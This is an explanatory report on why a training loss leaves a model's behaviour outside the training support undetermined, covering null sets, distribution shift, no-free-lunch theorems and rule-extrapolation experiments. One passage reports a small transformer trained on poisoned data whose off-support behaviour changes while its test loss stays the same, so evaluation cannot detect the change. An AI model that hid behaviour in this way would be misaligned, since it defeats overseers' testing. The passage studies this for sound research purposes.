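# Why a training loss leaves behaviour outside the training distribution undetermined, and the limits of that argument

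## Training losses, distributions and support

A training loss is a number that measures how badly a machine learning model does on its training examples. Training is a search for parameter values that make this number small. Because the loss is an average over a particular collection of inputs, two models can have exactly the same loss and still behave very differently on other kinds of input. Statisticians have long known this, and the simplest proof takes a few lines. Researchers disagree about how much follows from it. Language models get many prompts unlike anything in their training data, and they often handle them well.

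### The loss as an average

Here, a model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns an output $f(x)$. Each training example pairs an input with a target $y$, the answer the model should give. The input might be a photograph and the target the word "dog". A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ turns one output and one target into a penalty. For numerical targets, a common choice is the squared difference between output and target. For a model that outputs probabilities, the usual penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer.

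The training distribution, written $P$, is the probability distribution from which the training inputs and their targets come. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes this as an idealisation: real data need not come from any simple random mechanism, but the assumption lets theorists separate the examples at hand from the larger population behind them. The expected loss is the average penalty over that population:

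$$L_P(f) = \int \ell(f(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

The expected loss is the sum of the penalties on all possible pairs of input and target, each weighted by the probability of that pair. Many texts call it the population risk or true risk.

Nobody can compute this integral for a realistic problem, because nobody knows $P$. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives this as the reason for working with a sample instead. Given $n$ training examples, the training loss is

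$$\hat{L}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

If the examples are independent draws and $f$ is fixed in advance, the training loss approaches the expected loss as $n$ grows. But the training procedure picks a model because it does well on those same examples, so the model's training loss tends to be lower than its expected loss. Much of learning theory deals with the size of this gap. The argument examined in this report does not depend on the gap, and would hold even if we had unlimited data and knew the expected loss of every model exactly.

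### Null sets and support

Suppose $P$ draws inputs uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1, and the target is always the square of the input. The probability that an input lands in some part of the interval is the length of that part. A single point such as 0.5 has length zero and therefore probability zero. The interval from 2 to 3 also has probability zero, but because $P$ never produces inputs there.

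A null set is a set of inputs to which $P$ gives probability zero. A statement holds "almost everywhere" if the inputs at which it fails form a null set. For example, suppose one function is $x^2$ and another equals $x^2$ except at 0.5, where it returns 7. If $P$ gives 0.5 probability zero, the two functions are equal almost everywhere, so they have the same expected loss.

The support of $P$ is the smallest closed set of inputs that has probability one ("closed" means that the set contains its own boundary points). In the example, it is the interval from 0 to 1, including the endpoints. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) uses an equivalent test that is easier to apply to individual points: an input belongs to the support if every open region around it, however small, has positive probability. The point 0.5 is in the support because any interval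 around it has some length and therefore positive probability, while 2 is outside it because $P$ gives probability zero to everything between 1.9 and 2.1.

A null set can lie inside the support or outside it, but for most models in use only those outside matter much, because neural networks usually compute continuous functions. A continuous function cannot jump to 7 at the single point 0.5. Its values would also have to change on a small interval around that point, and the interval has positive probability, so the expected loss would change. At 2, which is outside the support, a continuous function can take any value without changing the expected loss.

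Outside the support, $P$ leaves the targets as undetermined as the model. Chen and Xia point out that the relation between input and target which $P$ defines is unique only almost everywhere, and arbitrary outside the support. In the example, a rule that returns $x^2$ up to 1 and stays at 1 from then on fits $P$ as well as $x^2$ does, so calling 4 the right answer at $x = 2$ relies on something other than $P$.

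Few real distributions have such sharp boundaries. Suppose instead that one input in a million, on average, comes from the stretch between 2 and 3, and the rest come from the original interval as before. The support now includes that stretch, but a training run of 10,000 examples has about a 99 per cent chance of containing no input from it. If no single penalty can exceed 1, even the worst possible behaviour there adds at most one millionth to the expected loss. (Without an upper limit on penalties, it could add more.) The effective support is the set of inputs probable enough under $P$ for a training run of a given size to sample them and for errors on them to change the loss noticeably. This set has no exact boundary, and it depends on the size of the training run. A run of ten billion examples would include about ten thousand inputs from the rare stretch, though whether errors on them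 would noticeably change the loss depends on how precisely the loss is measured.

### Text as a case of the same average

Language models fit this template. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The input is a prefix, meaning the tokens up to some point in a text, and the target is the next token. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token.

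Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, write the expected loss as an average inside an average. With $q(w \mid s)$ for the probability that the model gives to token $w$ after prefix $s$, it is

$$L_P(q) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\, \mathbb{E}_{w \mid s}\left[-\log q(w \mid s)\right]$$

where the outer average runs over prefixes as they occur in the corpus distribution and the inner one over the tokens that follow each prefix. They also state which model minimises it: the one that reproduces the true next-word probabilities after every prefix in the support. The result covers no other prefixes.

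For a finite training set, Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, groups identical prefixes together, which makes the weighting visible:

$$\hat{L}(q) = -\sum_{j} \hat{\pi}_j \sum_{w} \hat{p}_j(w) \log q(w \mid s_j)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_j$ is the share of training examples whose prefix is $s_j$, and $\hat{p}_j(w)$ is the share of those that continue with $w$. If four of 1,000 training examples have the prefix "the food was", and three continue with "good" and one with "cold", that prefix contributes $0.004\left(-\tfrac{3}{4}\log q(\text{good}) - \tfrac{1}{4}\log q(\text{cold})\right)$ to the loss. A prefix that never occurs has weight zero, so the model's predictions after it do not affect the loss.

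Unlike the independent examples of the textbook case, successive predictions within a document are correlated, because they share most of their prefix. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes this correlation when comparing this loss with the one for classifying independent images. The loss is still an average, but a billion tokens of text provide less evidence about the expected loss than a billion independent examples would.

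Short prefixes recur constantly in a large corpus, but long ones seldom do because so many are possible. *Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions* (2024) builds this expectation into its method. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prefixes of twenty tokens, and a corpus of ten trillion tokens can contain at most about $10^{13}$ of them. Most of the missing prefixes are gibberish, but a great many are sensible, so a long prompt that someone types today is very likely absent from the training set.

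A prompt can be absent from the training set and still lie in the support. Prefixes are discrete, so one lies outside the support exactly when its probability under $P$ is zero, and many sentences that nobody has yet written have a tiny but nonzero probability. It is hard to say whether any sensible sentence has exactly zero probability under whatever process produces web text. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, treat vanishingly small probabilities as a more realistic assumption for language models than exact zeros, so the effective support is usually the more useful notion for these models.

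### How deployment inputs can differ

A deployed model's inputs come from some distribution $Q$, which may not be $P$. Inputs from any distribution other than $P$ are called out-of-distribution (OOD). The term is very broad. *Towards a theory of out-of-distribution learning* (Geisa, Mehta et al., 2021) allows the training and evaluation distributions to be unrelated, but adds that a problem is solvable only if they are related in some way. The term covers at least three different situations, and the running example can illustrate all of them.

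The test distribution may contain the same inputs as the training distribution in different proportions. For example, suppose $Q$ has density $2x$ on the same interval from 0 to 1, so larger values are more likely. Every region with positive probability under $Q$ also has positive probability under $P$. A standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the penalty on each training example by the ratio of its density under $Q$ to its density under $P$, which here is $2x$. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the reweighted expected loss equals the expected loss under $Q$ whenever the training support covers the test support.

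Inputs may also fall outside the support of $P$. If $Q$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 2, half of its inputs land where $P$ has no probability, and there are no training examples in that half to reweight. Fang and colleagues show that, for any loss function that is always positive, the reweighted loss is then strictly lower than the true one because it omits the penalties on the uncovered inputs. They illustrate the problem with points spread over a two-by-two grid of squares, with training points only in the two left squares. Importance weighting performed well on the whole grid in one version of the task and failed completely in another. Prediction at inputs outside the support is called extrapolation, and this small example suggests that it can succeed even when the loss includes no penalties for those inputs.

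Finally, the relation between input and target may change. Suppose $Q$ draws inputs exactly as $P$ does, but the target is now $1 - x^2$. A model that learned the old rule perfectly is now wrong except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The training loss did determine the model's behaviour on these inputs, but the rule the model learned no longer applies.

Handwritten digits give a less artificial version of the contrast. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) creates a shift in support by training on 0, 2 and 4 against 1, 3 and 5, then testing on 4, 6 and 8 against 5, 7 and 9, so the training data contain no 6, 7, 8 or 9. It creates a changed relation by training on all ten digits but putting 0 and 2 in the odd class and 1 and 3 in the even class, then testing with the odd and even digits correctly separated.

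Common terminology does not follow these distinctions. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the target unchanged, which covers both new proportions and new regions. Their example is a classifier trained on dogs on grass that is then shown a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. They place a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs in their other category, a change in the relation, although a fox photograph may well lie outside the training support too. Moreover, $P$ defines no relation outside its support, so it provides no baseline for saying that the relation there has changed. Chen and Xia show that the usual measure of such a change, an average gap between the old labelling rule and the new one, can take arbitrary values when the supports do not match.

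A small difference in the training distribution can also determine whether a later shift changes only the proportions of inputs or introduces new regions. Zhao describes a classification problem in which one feature always gives the correct label and a second, easier feature agrees with the label at a rate that varies between environments. If the easier feature agrees with the label 95 per cent of the time in training, a model that relies on it gets one example in twenty wrong, which raises its loss. If it always agrees, inputs on which the two features conflict have probability zero in training, and a model that follows the easier feature has the same expected loss as one that follows the reliable feature.

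### Undetermined by what?

If a change to a model affects its outputs only on inputs outside the support of the training distribution, its expected loss stays the same, so the loss gives no basis for preferring either version. "Support-invariance argument" is a convenient label for this reasoning, though not an established name. This is a case of underdetermination, in which several models satisfy the training criterion equally well but behave differently elsewhere.

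The loss does not determine the output at 2, but an actual training run does. A particular program, with particular data and a particular random seed, returns one function, and that function has one value at 2. Something other than the loss therefore determines that value. One factor may be the function class, the set of input-output functions that the architecture can represent. The initial parameters, the optimisation algorithm and any added penalty on complexity may matter too. Inductive bias is the general name for whatever makes a learning procedure return some functions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Thrampoulidis studies the optimiser's contribution to this bias under the name "implicit bias".

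Reizinger and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two statements. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string can begin with a prompt like "abaa", so the prompt has zero probability and the expected loss is the same whatever the model writes after it. Averaged over 20 runs, the trained model still completed 43.7 per cent of such prompts so that the whole string had equal numbers of a's and b's, up from zero before training. The researchers also trained two further models with an extra loss term, one on helpful data and one on poisoned data. Both reached the same minimal test loss as the ordinary model, but the rates of matching were very different.

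Those two models show that one cannot tell from the test loss alone which of these behaviours a model has. Because of the extra term, they are not evidence that ordinary training would produce such widely varying behaviour. The 43.7 per cent is far above what an untrained network achieves and far below reliable rule-following, so in this toy language the inductive bias favours one rule but does not guarantee that a model will follow it. For larger models and messier data, it is still unknown how far influences other than the loss determine behaviour outside the support, and whether anyone can predict that behaviour before the model is given such inputs.

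## Why models that agree on the support have the same loss

The support-invariance argument is a small theorem. Take two models $f$ and $g$, let $N$ be the set of inputs on which their outputs differ, and suppose that $N$ is a null set. The difference between their expected losses splits into a part inside $N$ and a part outside it:

$$L_P(f) - L_P(g) = \int_{x \in N} \big[\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(g(x), y)\big]\, dP(x,y) + \int_{x \notin N} \big[\ell(f(x), y) - \ell(g(x), y)\big]\, dP(x,y)$$

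The bracket is zero outside $N$, where the models return the same output. It may be very large inside $N$, but its integral over $N$ is still zero because $N$ has probability zero. The two losses are therefore equal. (The subtraction assumes that both losses are finite. If penalties are never negative and one loss is infinite, the other is too.) Two models that agree on the whole support meet the condition, because they can differ only outside the support, which has probability zero.

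The proof assumes only that the loss is an average of penalties, each depending on the model's output for a single input. It holds regardless of the architecture, the amount of data or the quality of the optimiser. Many training criteria also include terms that the theorem does not cover, such as a penalty on large weights. The converse does not hold, since two classifiers that each misclassify a different 5 per cent of the inputs have the same error rate but disagree on the support.

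The theorem covers only differences that leave every output on the support unchanged, so a gap in the training data is not enough to make it apply. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small transformers that recovered rules absent from their training data. A wrong guess about a missing rule led to wrong answers further along, and the loss penalised those answers.

### One extra unit

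Suppose $P$ draws inputs uniformly from 0 to 1 and the target is the input itself, $y = x$. Compare two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + 100\,\max(0,\, x - 1)$$

The term $\max(0, x-1)$ is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a standard component of neural networks. It outputs zero until $x$ reaches 1 and then rises in a straight line. Both models give exactly the right answer between 0 and 1, so both have zero loss. At $x = 2$, $f$ returns 2 and $g$ returns 102.

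The function $g$ is ordinary in that it is continuous and a ReLU network that computes $f$ needs only one more unit to compute it. If we replace the 100 with any coefficient $c$, the loss is still zero and the output at 2 is $2 + c$, so for any real number there is a zero-loss model that returns it at 2.

### Gradients, test sets and the ideal predictor

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. For a model $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$, the gradient of the expected loss is, under the usual smoothness conditions, an average over the same distribution:

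$$\nabla_\theta L_P(f_\theta) = \int \nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\, dP(x, y)$$

Inputs outside the support contribute nothing to the training loss or its gradient. In the example, the derivative of $g(x)$ with respect to the coefficient 100 is $\max(0, x-1)$, which is zero for every training input. If a network started training with that unit, gradient descent on the loss alone would leave the coefficient at 100.

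Training changes a model's outputs outside the support, because the same parameters produce all of its outputs. A model of the form $wx$ that learns $w = 1$ from inputs below 1 will also return 2 at $x = 2$. But that value results from fitting other inputs, and the training loss doesn't penalize it if it is wrong.

Held-out tests have the same limitation. Developers usually set aside some examples from $P$ and test the finished model on them. The probability that a million fresh draws from $P$ include any input from $N$ is zero, so $f$ and $g$ get the same score on every example. Replacing average error with another measure of the same answers doesn't change this, and neither does using a larger test set, unless its inputs come from a distribution other than $P$.

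One might hope that the ideal predictor, at least, has a definite value at 2. Under squared loss the ideal predictor is the conditional mean, $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$, the average target among examples with input $x$. For any model $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - Y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - m(X))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - m(X))^2\big]$$

The cross term vanishes because the deviations of $Y$ from $m(x)$ average to zero at each input. Only the first term on the right depends on $f$, and it is zero exactly when $f$ equals $m$ almost everywhere. So any two models that minimise the expected loss agree except on a set of inputs with probability zero.

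The conditional mean itself, however, is unique only up to null sets. Averaging over "the examples with input exactly 0.5" would mean dividing by that input's probability, which is zero. Mathematicians therefore define $m$ through regions. It is any function that satisfies

$$\int_{x \in A} m(x)\, dP(x, y) = \int_{x \in A} y\, dP(x, y)$$

for every (measurable) region $A$. Changing $m$ on a null set changes none of these integrals, so the altered function is an equally good conditional mean. In the example, both $f$ and $g$ qualify. Unlimited data and perfect optimisation would lead to a conditional mean, and the question of what it returns at 2 would still have no answer.

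The argument applies to learning algorithms as well as trained models. Suppose the correct answer for every input is $f(x)$ in one world and $g(x)$ in another. In both worlds, the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, where $f$ and $g$ agree, so the training data are the same. An algorithm that uses only those data returns the same model in both worlds, and whatever that model outputs at 2 is wrong by at least 50 in at least one of them. No algorithm can guarantee a good answer at 2 without some assumption about whether $f$ or $g$ is correct.

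### A language model and impossible prompts

The experiment by Reizinger and colleagues with a's and b's is the language-model version of this example. A valid string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The training set contained all 128 valid strings of up to 256 letters. The researchers then prompted the model with all 256 possible sequences of eight letters. Only five of these can begin a valid string, so the other 251 have probability zero.

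For such a prompt, $P$ defines no correct continuation. The conditional probability of a continuation is the probability of the prompt and continuation together, divided by the probability of the prompt, which here is zero over zero. A trained network still returns next-token probabilities for any prompt. After a prompt that starts with "abaa", no continuation can satisfy the rule about order, but the model can still make the numbers of a's and b's equal. Reizinger and colleagues use the term "rule extrapolation" for keeping to one rule after the prompt has broken another.

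The ordinary model's rate averaged 43.7 per cent, with individual runs between 34 and 63 per cent. The poisoned data, used in adversarial training, continued impossible prompts with one letter too many of one kind, and the rate was zero in every run. The helpful data, used in oracle training, had balanced continuations, and the rate averaged 83 per cent. The validation losses were 0.0215 for the ordinary model, 0.0223 for the adversarial one and 0.0199 for the oracle. Small differences like these are expected in real training runs, and the theorem does not imply them. The range from 34 to 63 per cent is better evidence of how much ordinary training varies.

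Five of the same researchers took part in a larger study, *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024), which compared several architectures on six artificial languages. Besides the transformer, the study tested the LSTM (an older recurrent network), its recent extension xLSTM, and Mamba, which processes a sequence through a running internal state. The table gives the results for the a-and-b language and for a variant with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's in that order. All four architectures followed both rules perfectly or almost perfectly on ordinary prompts.

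| Architecture | Test loss, a's and b's | Rule extrapolation | Test loss, a's, b's and c's | Rule extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022 | 66% | 0.024 | 19% |
| xLSTM | 0.019 | 44% | 0.017 | 12% |
| LSTM | 0.019 | 38% | 0.017 | 7% |
| Mamba | 0.019 | 30% | 0.017 | 10% |
| Random tokens | – | 15% | – | 0.3% |

The transformer had the highest loss of the four in both languages and extrapolated best in both, so anyone choosing by test loss would have rejected it. These figures need some caution because each is an average over only five runs, the runs varied widely, and Mészáros and colleagues report the highest accuracy that each run reached. Their baseline, a model that picks tokens at random, balances the letters 15 per cent of the time, which is stricter than the zero that Reizinger and colleagues took from an untrained network.

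The transformer's advantage did not hold for every language. In the language of b's followed by an even number of a's, it ended with an even number of a's on only 7 per cent of impossible prompts, compared with 100 per cent for the LSTM. But the transformer also failed on most ordinary prompts, so this was not purely a failure of extrapolation. Its test loss was only slightly higher than the LSTM's (0.039 against 0.037), which suggests that the loss can be a coarse measure of rule-following even on the support.

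Networks with the same architecture can also behave differently. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes small networks trained on bracket sequences, which could learn either to count opening and closing brackets or to check that they nest properly. On test sequences where the two rules conflict, every LSTM scored above 60 per cent when judged by the nesting rule. The transformers split into a group near zero, which had learned to count, and a smaller group near 90 per cent.

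Mészáros and colleagues also give a theoretical explanation of why more data would not close such gaps. They start from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that gives every computable explanation of the data some initial weight, usually more for simpler ones. In its standard form, the choice of initial weights stops mattering as data accumulate. They adapt the method to a learner that trains on one distribution and then receives a prompt with probability zero under it. Several explanations then remain consistent with the data however much there is, and they can lead to different predictions for the prompt, so the learner's prediction always depends on the initial weights.

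### Grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the same problem in the mid-twentieth century, using the invented word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and observed before a certain time $t$, or blue and not observed before $t$. Every emerald examined before $t$ is green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses give different colours for an emerald first examined later. Emeralds examined before $t$ correspond to inputs between 0 and 1, and "all emeralds are grue" corresponds to $g$.

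Goodman argued that "grue" seems contrived, with a date hidden in its definition, only because we start from "green" and "blue". Suppose "bleen" means blue if observed before $t$, otherwise green. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue if observed before $t$, otherwise bleen". Similarly, $g$ needs one more unit than $f$ in a network built from ordinary ReLUs, but in a network whose basic unit computed $g$, $f$ would need the extra part. Learning by induction requires a distinction between predicates that one may project onto new cases and predicates that one may not, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) summarises the problem, but the observations do not provide that distinction.

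### Wolpert's theorem and the reply to it

*The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) gives the problem a form specific to machine learning. It measures an algorithm by its off-training-set error, the average error on inputs that were not in its training set. The paper shows that for any two algorithms, there are "as many" possible targets on which the first does better as there are on which the second does better. This holds even when one algorithm selects the method that did best on held-out data and the other selects the method that did worst. Such results are called no-free-lunch theorems.

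Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain the reasoning with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. Suppose a learner has tasted six kinds. Each of the other two could be tasty or not, which gives four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right in one combination, one right in two, and neither right in one. If all four combinations are equally likely, its average error on these two kinds is one half, the same as for a coin toss.

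Much of the dispute is about treating every labelling as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming that the six known bowls carry no information about the other two, which makes learning impossible by definition. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, treats equal weighting as a mathematical tool rather than a description of the world, and maintains that anyone who prefers one algorithm to another needs an assumption about which targets are likely. The support-invariance argument avoids this dispute because it compares two models under a single fixed distribution and does not average over targets.

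Baxter (1999) gives a different reply in *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error*. He points out that in Wolpert's set-up the test distribution changes with the training set, because it must exclude the inputs the learner has seen. He finds this too harsh, because it covers an adversary who picks the test after looking at the training data. If the test distribution is instead fixed in advance, it must give probability zero to every input that could appear in any training set, so the training and test distributions have disjoint supports. Baxter compares this to training a network on handwritten characters and asking it to recognise faces. He argues that nobody would do that, so the theorem has little relevance to machine learning.

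This reply to Wolpert is weaker than it looks. Sterkenburg and Grünwald restate the theorem for a single input distribution that generates both training and test inputs, with seen inputs left out of the score. Leaving them out often changes the error very little. In their example, inputs have 40 yes-or-no features, spread evenly over all combinations, and the training set has fewer than a million examples. The off-training-set error and the ordinary error then differ, on average, by less than about one part in a million. So if all labellings were equally likely, an algorithm's ordinary error would also be almost exactly one half, even though the supports are identical. Baxter anticipates the case of very large input spaces and answers that "almost never" seeing a training input again is different from never seeing one. That is true, but here the difference changes the error by only about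 a millionth. Learning works in practice because labels follow patterns, and overlap between the supports would not make it work without those patterns.

Another no-free-lunch theorem doesn't need disjoint supports, because its training and test examples come from the same distribution. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of it. For any learning algorithm for yes-or-no questions, and any number of training examples $m$ smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution for which a perfect predictor exists but on which the algorithm has an error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The proof takes $2m$ equally likely inputs and considers every way of labelling them. The training set leaves at least half of these inputs unseen, and averaged over the labellings, the algorithm gets half of the unseen ones wrong.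 Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, so its expected error is at least 1/4 for at least one labelling. The figures 1/8 and 1/7 then follow from a standard inequality.

Baxter identifies the case in which training data alone guarantee nothing, which is the case the support-invariance argument is about. He dismisses it using the example of characters and faces, which are unrelated as well as disjoint. But distributions with disjoint supports can still be closely related, as when inputs below 1 and inputs between 2 and 3 follow the same rule. Baxter also notes that practitioners try to make the training and test distributions the same where possible. His reply is fair when they succeed, but it does not help with a deployed model whose users can type any prompt.

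### Why the argument is not a forecast

The proof doesn't require $P$ to be the true source of the data, so $P$ can be the empirical distribution, which gives probability $1/n$ to each of the $n$ training examples. The expected loss is then the training loss, the support contains only those $n$ examples, and every other input belongs to a null set. So the training loss leaves the output undetermined at every input outside the training set, including inputs that lie between two training inputs. For example, given 1,000 draws from between 0 and 1, a function that returns $x$ at those 1,000 points and 7,000 everywhere else has zero training loss.

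Trained networks do well on fresh samples from $P$, which is why people use them. So even when the loss does not determine the output, the output need not be arbitrary. If it were, nearly every held-out test of the past few decades would have failed. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that large networks can represent practically any continuous function and usually have many parameter settings with zero training error, yet the standard optimiser tends towards very particular ones. Because training does not choose among zero-loss functions at random, the fact that badly behaved ones vastly outnumber well-behaved ones does not show that training will find a bad one.

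Theorists already accept that many models minimise the training loss and that something besides the loss explains why the ones training finds do well on new samples. Reizinger and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the test loss. They argue that many models minimise it too, so researchers should ask what determines which one training finds.

The parallel supports the idea that inductive bias can produce regular behaviour where the loss is silent. It gives much less reason to expect that the behaviour will be correct outside the support. On fresh samples from $P$, developers can measure a model's errors and discard methods that do badly, so the methods in common use have survived a long selection for exactly this kind of success. There is also a theoretical guarantee. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove that if an algorithm picks the classifier with the fewest training errors from a finite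 class $\mathcal{F}$, its expected error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log |\mathcal{F}|}{2n}}$$

whatever the distribution. With a million classifiers and 10,000 examples, that is less than 3 percentage points.

Neither the testing nor the guarantee covers inputs outside the support. For example, a class might contain only $f$ and $g$. Both have zero loss, so an algorithm that minimises the training loss is certain to pick a model with the lowest expected loss in the class. The chosen model's output at 2 could still be either 2 or 102.

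## Rare inputs and wider training data

The exact form of the support-invariance argument applies only to inputs with probability zero. Web text includes misspellings, abandoned code, bad translations and deliberate nonsense, so it may leave very few such inputs. If every prompt has some positive probability, however small, the expected loss depends on a language model's behaviour on every prompt. Reizinger and colleagues accept that when every sequence has positive probability, only one set of next-token predictions minimises the expected loss. Developers who notice a gap in their data can also collect or write examples to fill it.

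This objection is mathematically correct, but the solution is unique only at the exact minimum, which no real training run reaches. Two models whose losses differ in the ninth decimal place have effectively the same loss. So how much the objection matters in practice depends on how much the loss rises when a model misbehaves on rare inputs, and on whether the training sample contains any such inputs.

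### The cost of a rare failure

Suppose two models $f$ and $g$ return the same outputs except on a region $R$ with probability $p$, and suppose every penalty lies between 0 and $B$. The proof for null sets carries over almost unchanged. Outside $R$ the penalties cancel, and inside it they cannot differ by more than $B$, so

$$|L_P(f) - L_P(g)| \le \int_{x \in R} B \, dP(x,y) = pB$$

Setting $p = 0$ gives back the exact result, and with $p = 10^{-9}$ and $B = 1$ the limit is one billionth.

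The training sample may also contain nothing from the region. The probability that $n$ independent examples all miss it is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. For $p = 10^{-9}$:

| Training examples | Expected number from the region | Probability of none |
|---|---|---|
| $10^8$ | 0.1 | 90% |
| $10^9$ | 1 | 37% |
| $10^{10}$ | 10 | 0.005% |

A hundredfold increase in data makes a rare input that was probably missing from the training set almost certain to appear, but it does not give failures on that input more weight in the average loss. Ten examples out of ten billion still have only one billionth of the weight. The model may still learn from them, because gradient descent uses small batches, and a rare example has far more weight in its own batch than in the average over the whole dataset. The bound limits what anyone can infer from the value of the loss, but not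 what training does with a rare example.

The calculation also assumes that examples are independent, but text is grouped into documents. If the rare prefixes always occur a hundred at a time in a single document, an average of ten examples means an average of only 0.1 documents, and the chance that the training data contains none goes back up to 90 per cent.

The $p$ in the bound is the total probability of all the inputs on which behaviour changes. Almost every long prompt is rare on its own, but a model that handled all of them badly would have a very high loss. A million separate regions of probability $10^{-9}$ each add up to one input in a thousand, so failing in all of them could raise the loss by as much as $0.001B$. Low loss is therefore decent evidence against failures that are widespread among rare inputs, but very weak evidence against a failure confined to a few of them.

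### Losses without an upper limit

Squared error has no maximum, so a rare mistake can raise the expected loss noticeably if it is large enough. Take $f(x) = x$ and $g(x) = x + 100\max(0, x-1)$ again, with $y = x$ as the target, and let one input in a million come from between 2 and 3. The average squared error of $g$ on those inputs is about 23,300, which adds 0.023 to its expected loss, an increase a developer could easily notice. If the coefficient is 0.1 instead of 100, the model returns 2.1 at $x = 2$, but the extra loss is only about $2 \times 10^{-8}$, so the error can go undetected.

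Cross-entropy, the logarithmic penalty used for language models, has no maximum either, but it grows slowly as the probability given to the actual next token approaches zero. A probability of $10^{-13}$ gives a penalty of only about 30. For a region of probability $10^{-9}$ to raise the loss by 0.01, the average penalty there would have to be ten million. Developers can also impose a maximum. If they mix 1 per cent of a uniform distribution over 50,000 tokens into the model's predictions, every token gets a probability of at least $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so no penalty exceeds about 15.4 and the $pB$ bound applies.

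Cross-entropy gives a large penalty only when a model assigns very little probability to the actual next token, but a model's behaviour can change without this happening. Suppose a model always outputs its most probable token, and assigns 51 per cent probability to the right token and 49 per cent to a wrong one. Swapping these probabilities makes the output wrong and raises the penalty only from 0.67 to 0.71.

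### A nearly perfect model that cannot learn from its prompt

Reizinger and colleagues use such a swap to prove that a model can come arbitrarily close to the minimum loss and still lack in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In their illustration, the examples pair "Gandhi was" with "Indian" and "Jefferson was" with "American", and the model has to give the nationality of another person.

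The proof builds on a result by Xie and colleagues about an artificial training distribution $p$, in which each document comes from a randomly chosen hidden Markov model (a process that moves between unseen states and emits a token from each). They showed that a model that reproduces $p$ exactly will answer correctly once the prompt contains enough examples.

Reizinger and colleagues then construct a second model $q$ that agrees with $p$ everywhere except on the answer to a prompt with $n$ examples. Call the two largest answer probabilities under $p$ $a_1$ and $a_2$. The new model replaces them with

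$$\frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} - \frac{\delta}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{a_1 + a_2}{2} + \frac{\delta}{2}$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny positive number. The runner-up is now the most probable answer, so $q$ answers wrongly.

The expected cross-entropy of $q$ exceeds that of $p$ by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

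Only sequences $t$ in the form of a prompt contribute to the sum, because the two models agree on all others and the logarithm there is zero. If $\delta$ is small compared with $a_1$, the ratio on those sequences is at most slightly above 2, so its logarithm is at most about 0.7. The remaining factor is the probability that a training document has this form, with a separator after every example. Under the proof's assumptions, each further separator multiplies that probability by at most some constant $c$ below 1. The KL divergence is therefore at most about $0.7\,c^n$, and longer prompts make it arbitrarily small. With $c = 0.5$ and 20 examples, it is less than one millionth.

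The result as stated covers prompts of only one length at a time, so $q$ could still learn from shorter ones. It extends easily to every prompt with 20 or more examples. Swapping the answers for all of them raises the loss by at most the sum of a geometric series, which for $c = 0.5$ is only twice the first term.

Reizinger and colleagues call this situation ε-non-identifiability, meaning that some model within a distance ε of the true distribution lacks a property that the true distribution has. It is the language-model counterpart of the $pB$ bound, and it shows that full support does not determine behaviour on every input, even with infinite data, unless training also reaches the exact minimum. But the proof only shows that $q$ exists, and gives no reason to expect training to find it. Reizinger and colleagues note that even small transformers with imperfect test loss do learn from their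 prompts, and they suggest inductive bias as the explanation. Sequences that resemble such prompts are also probably much more common in real text than in the artificial distribution, because real text contains glossaries, quizzes and lists of worked examples.

### When a low training loss carries over

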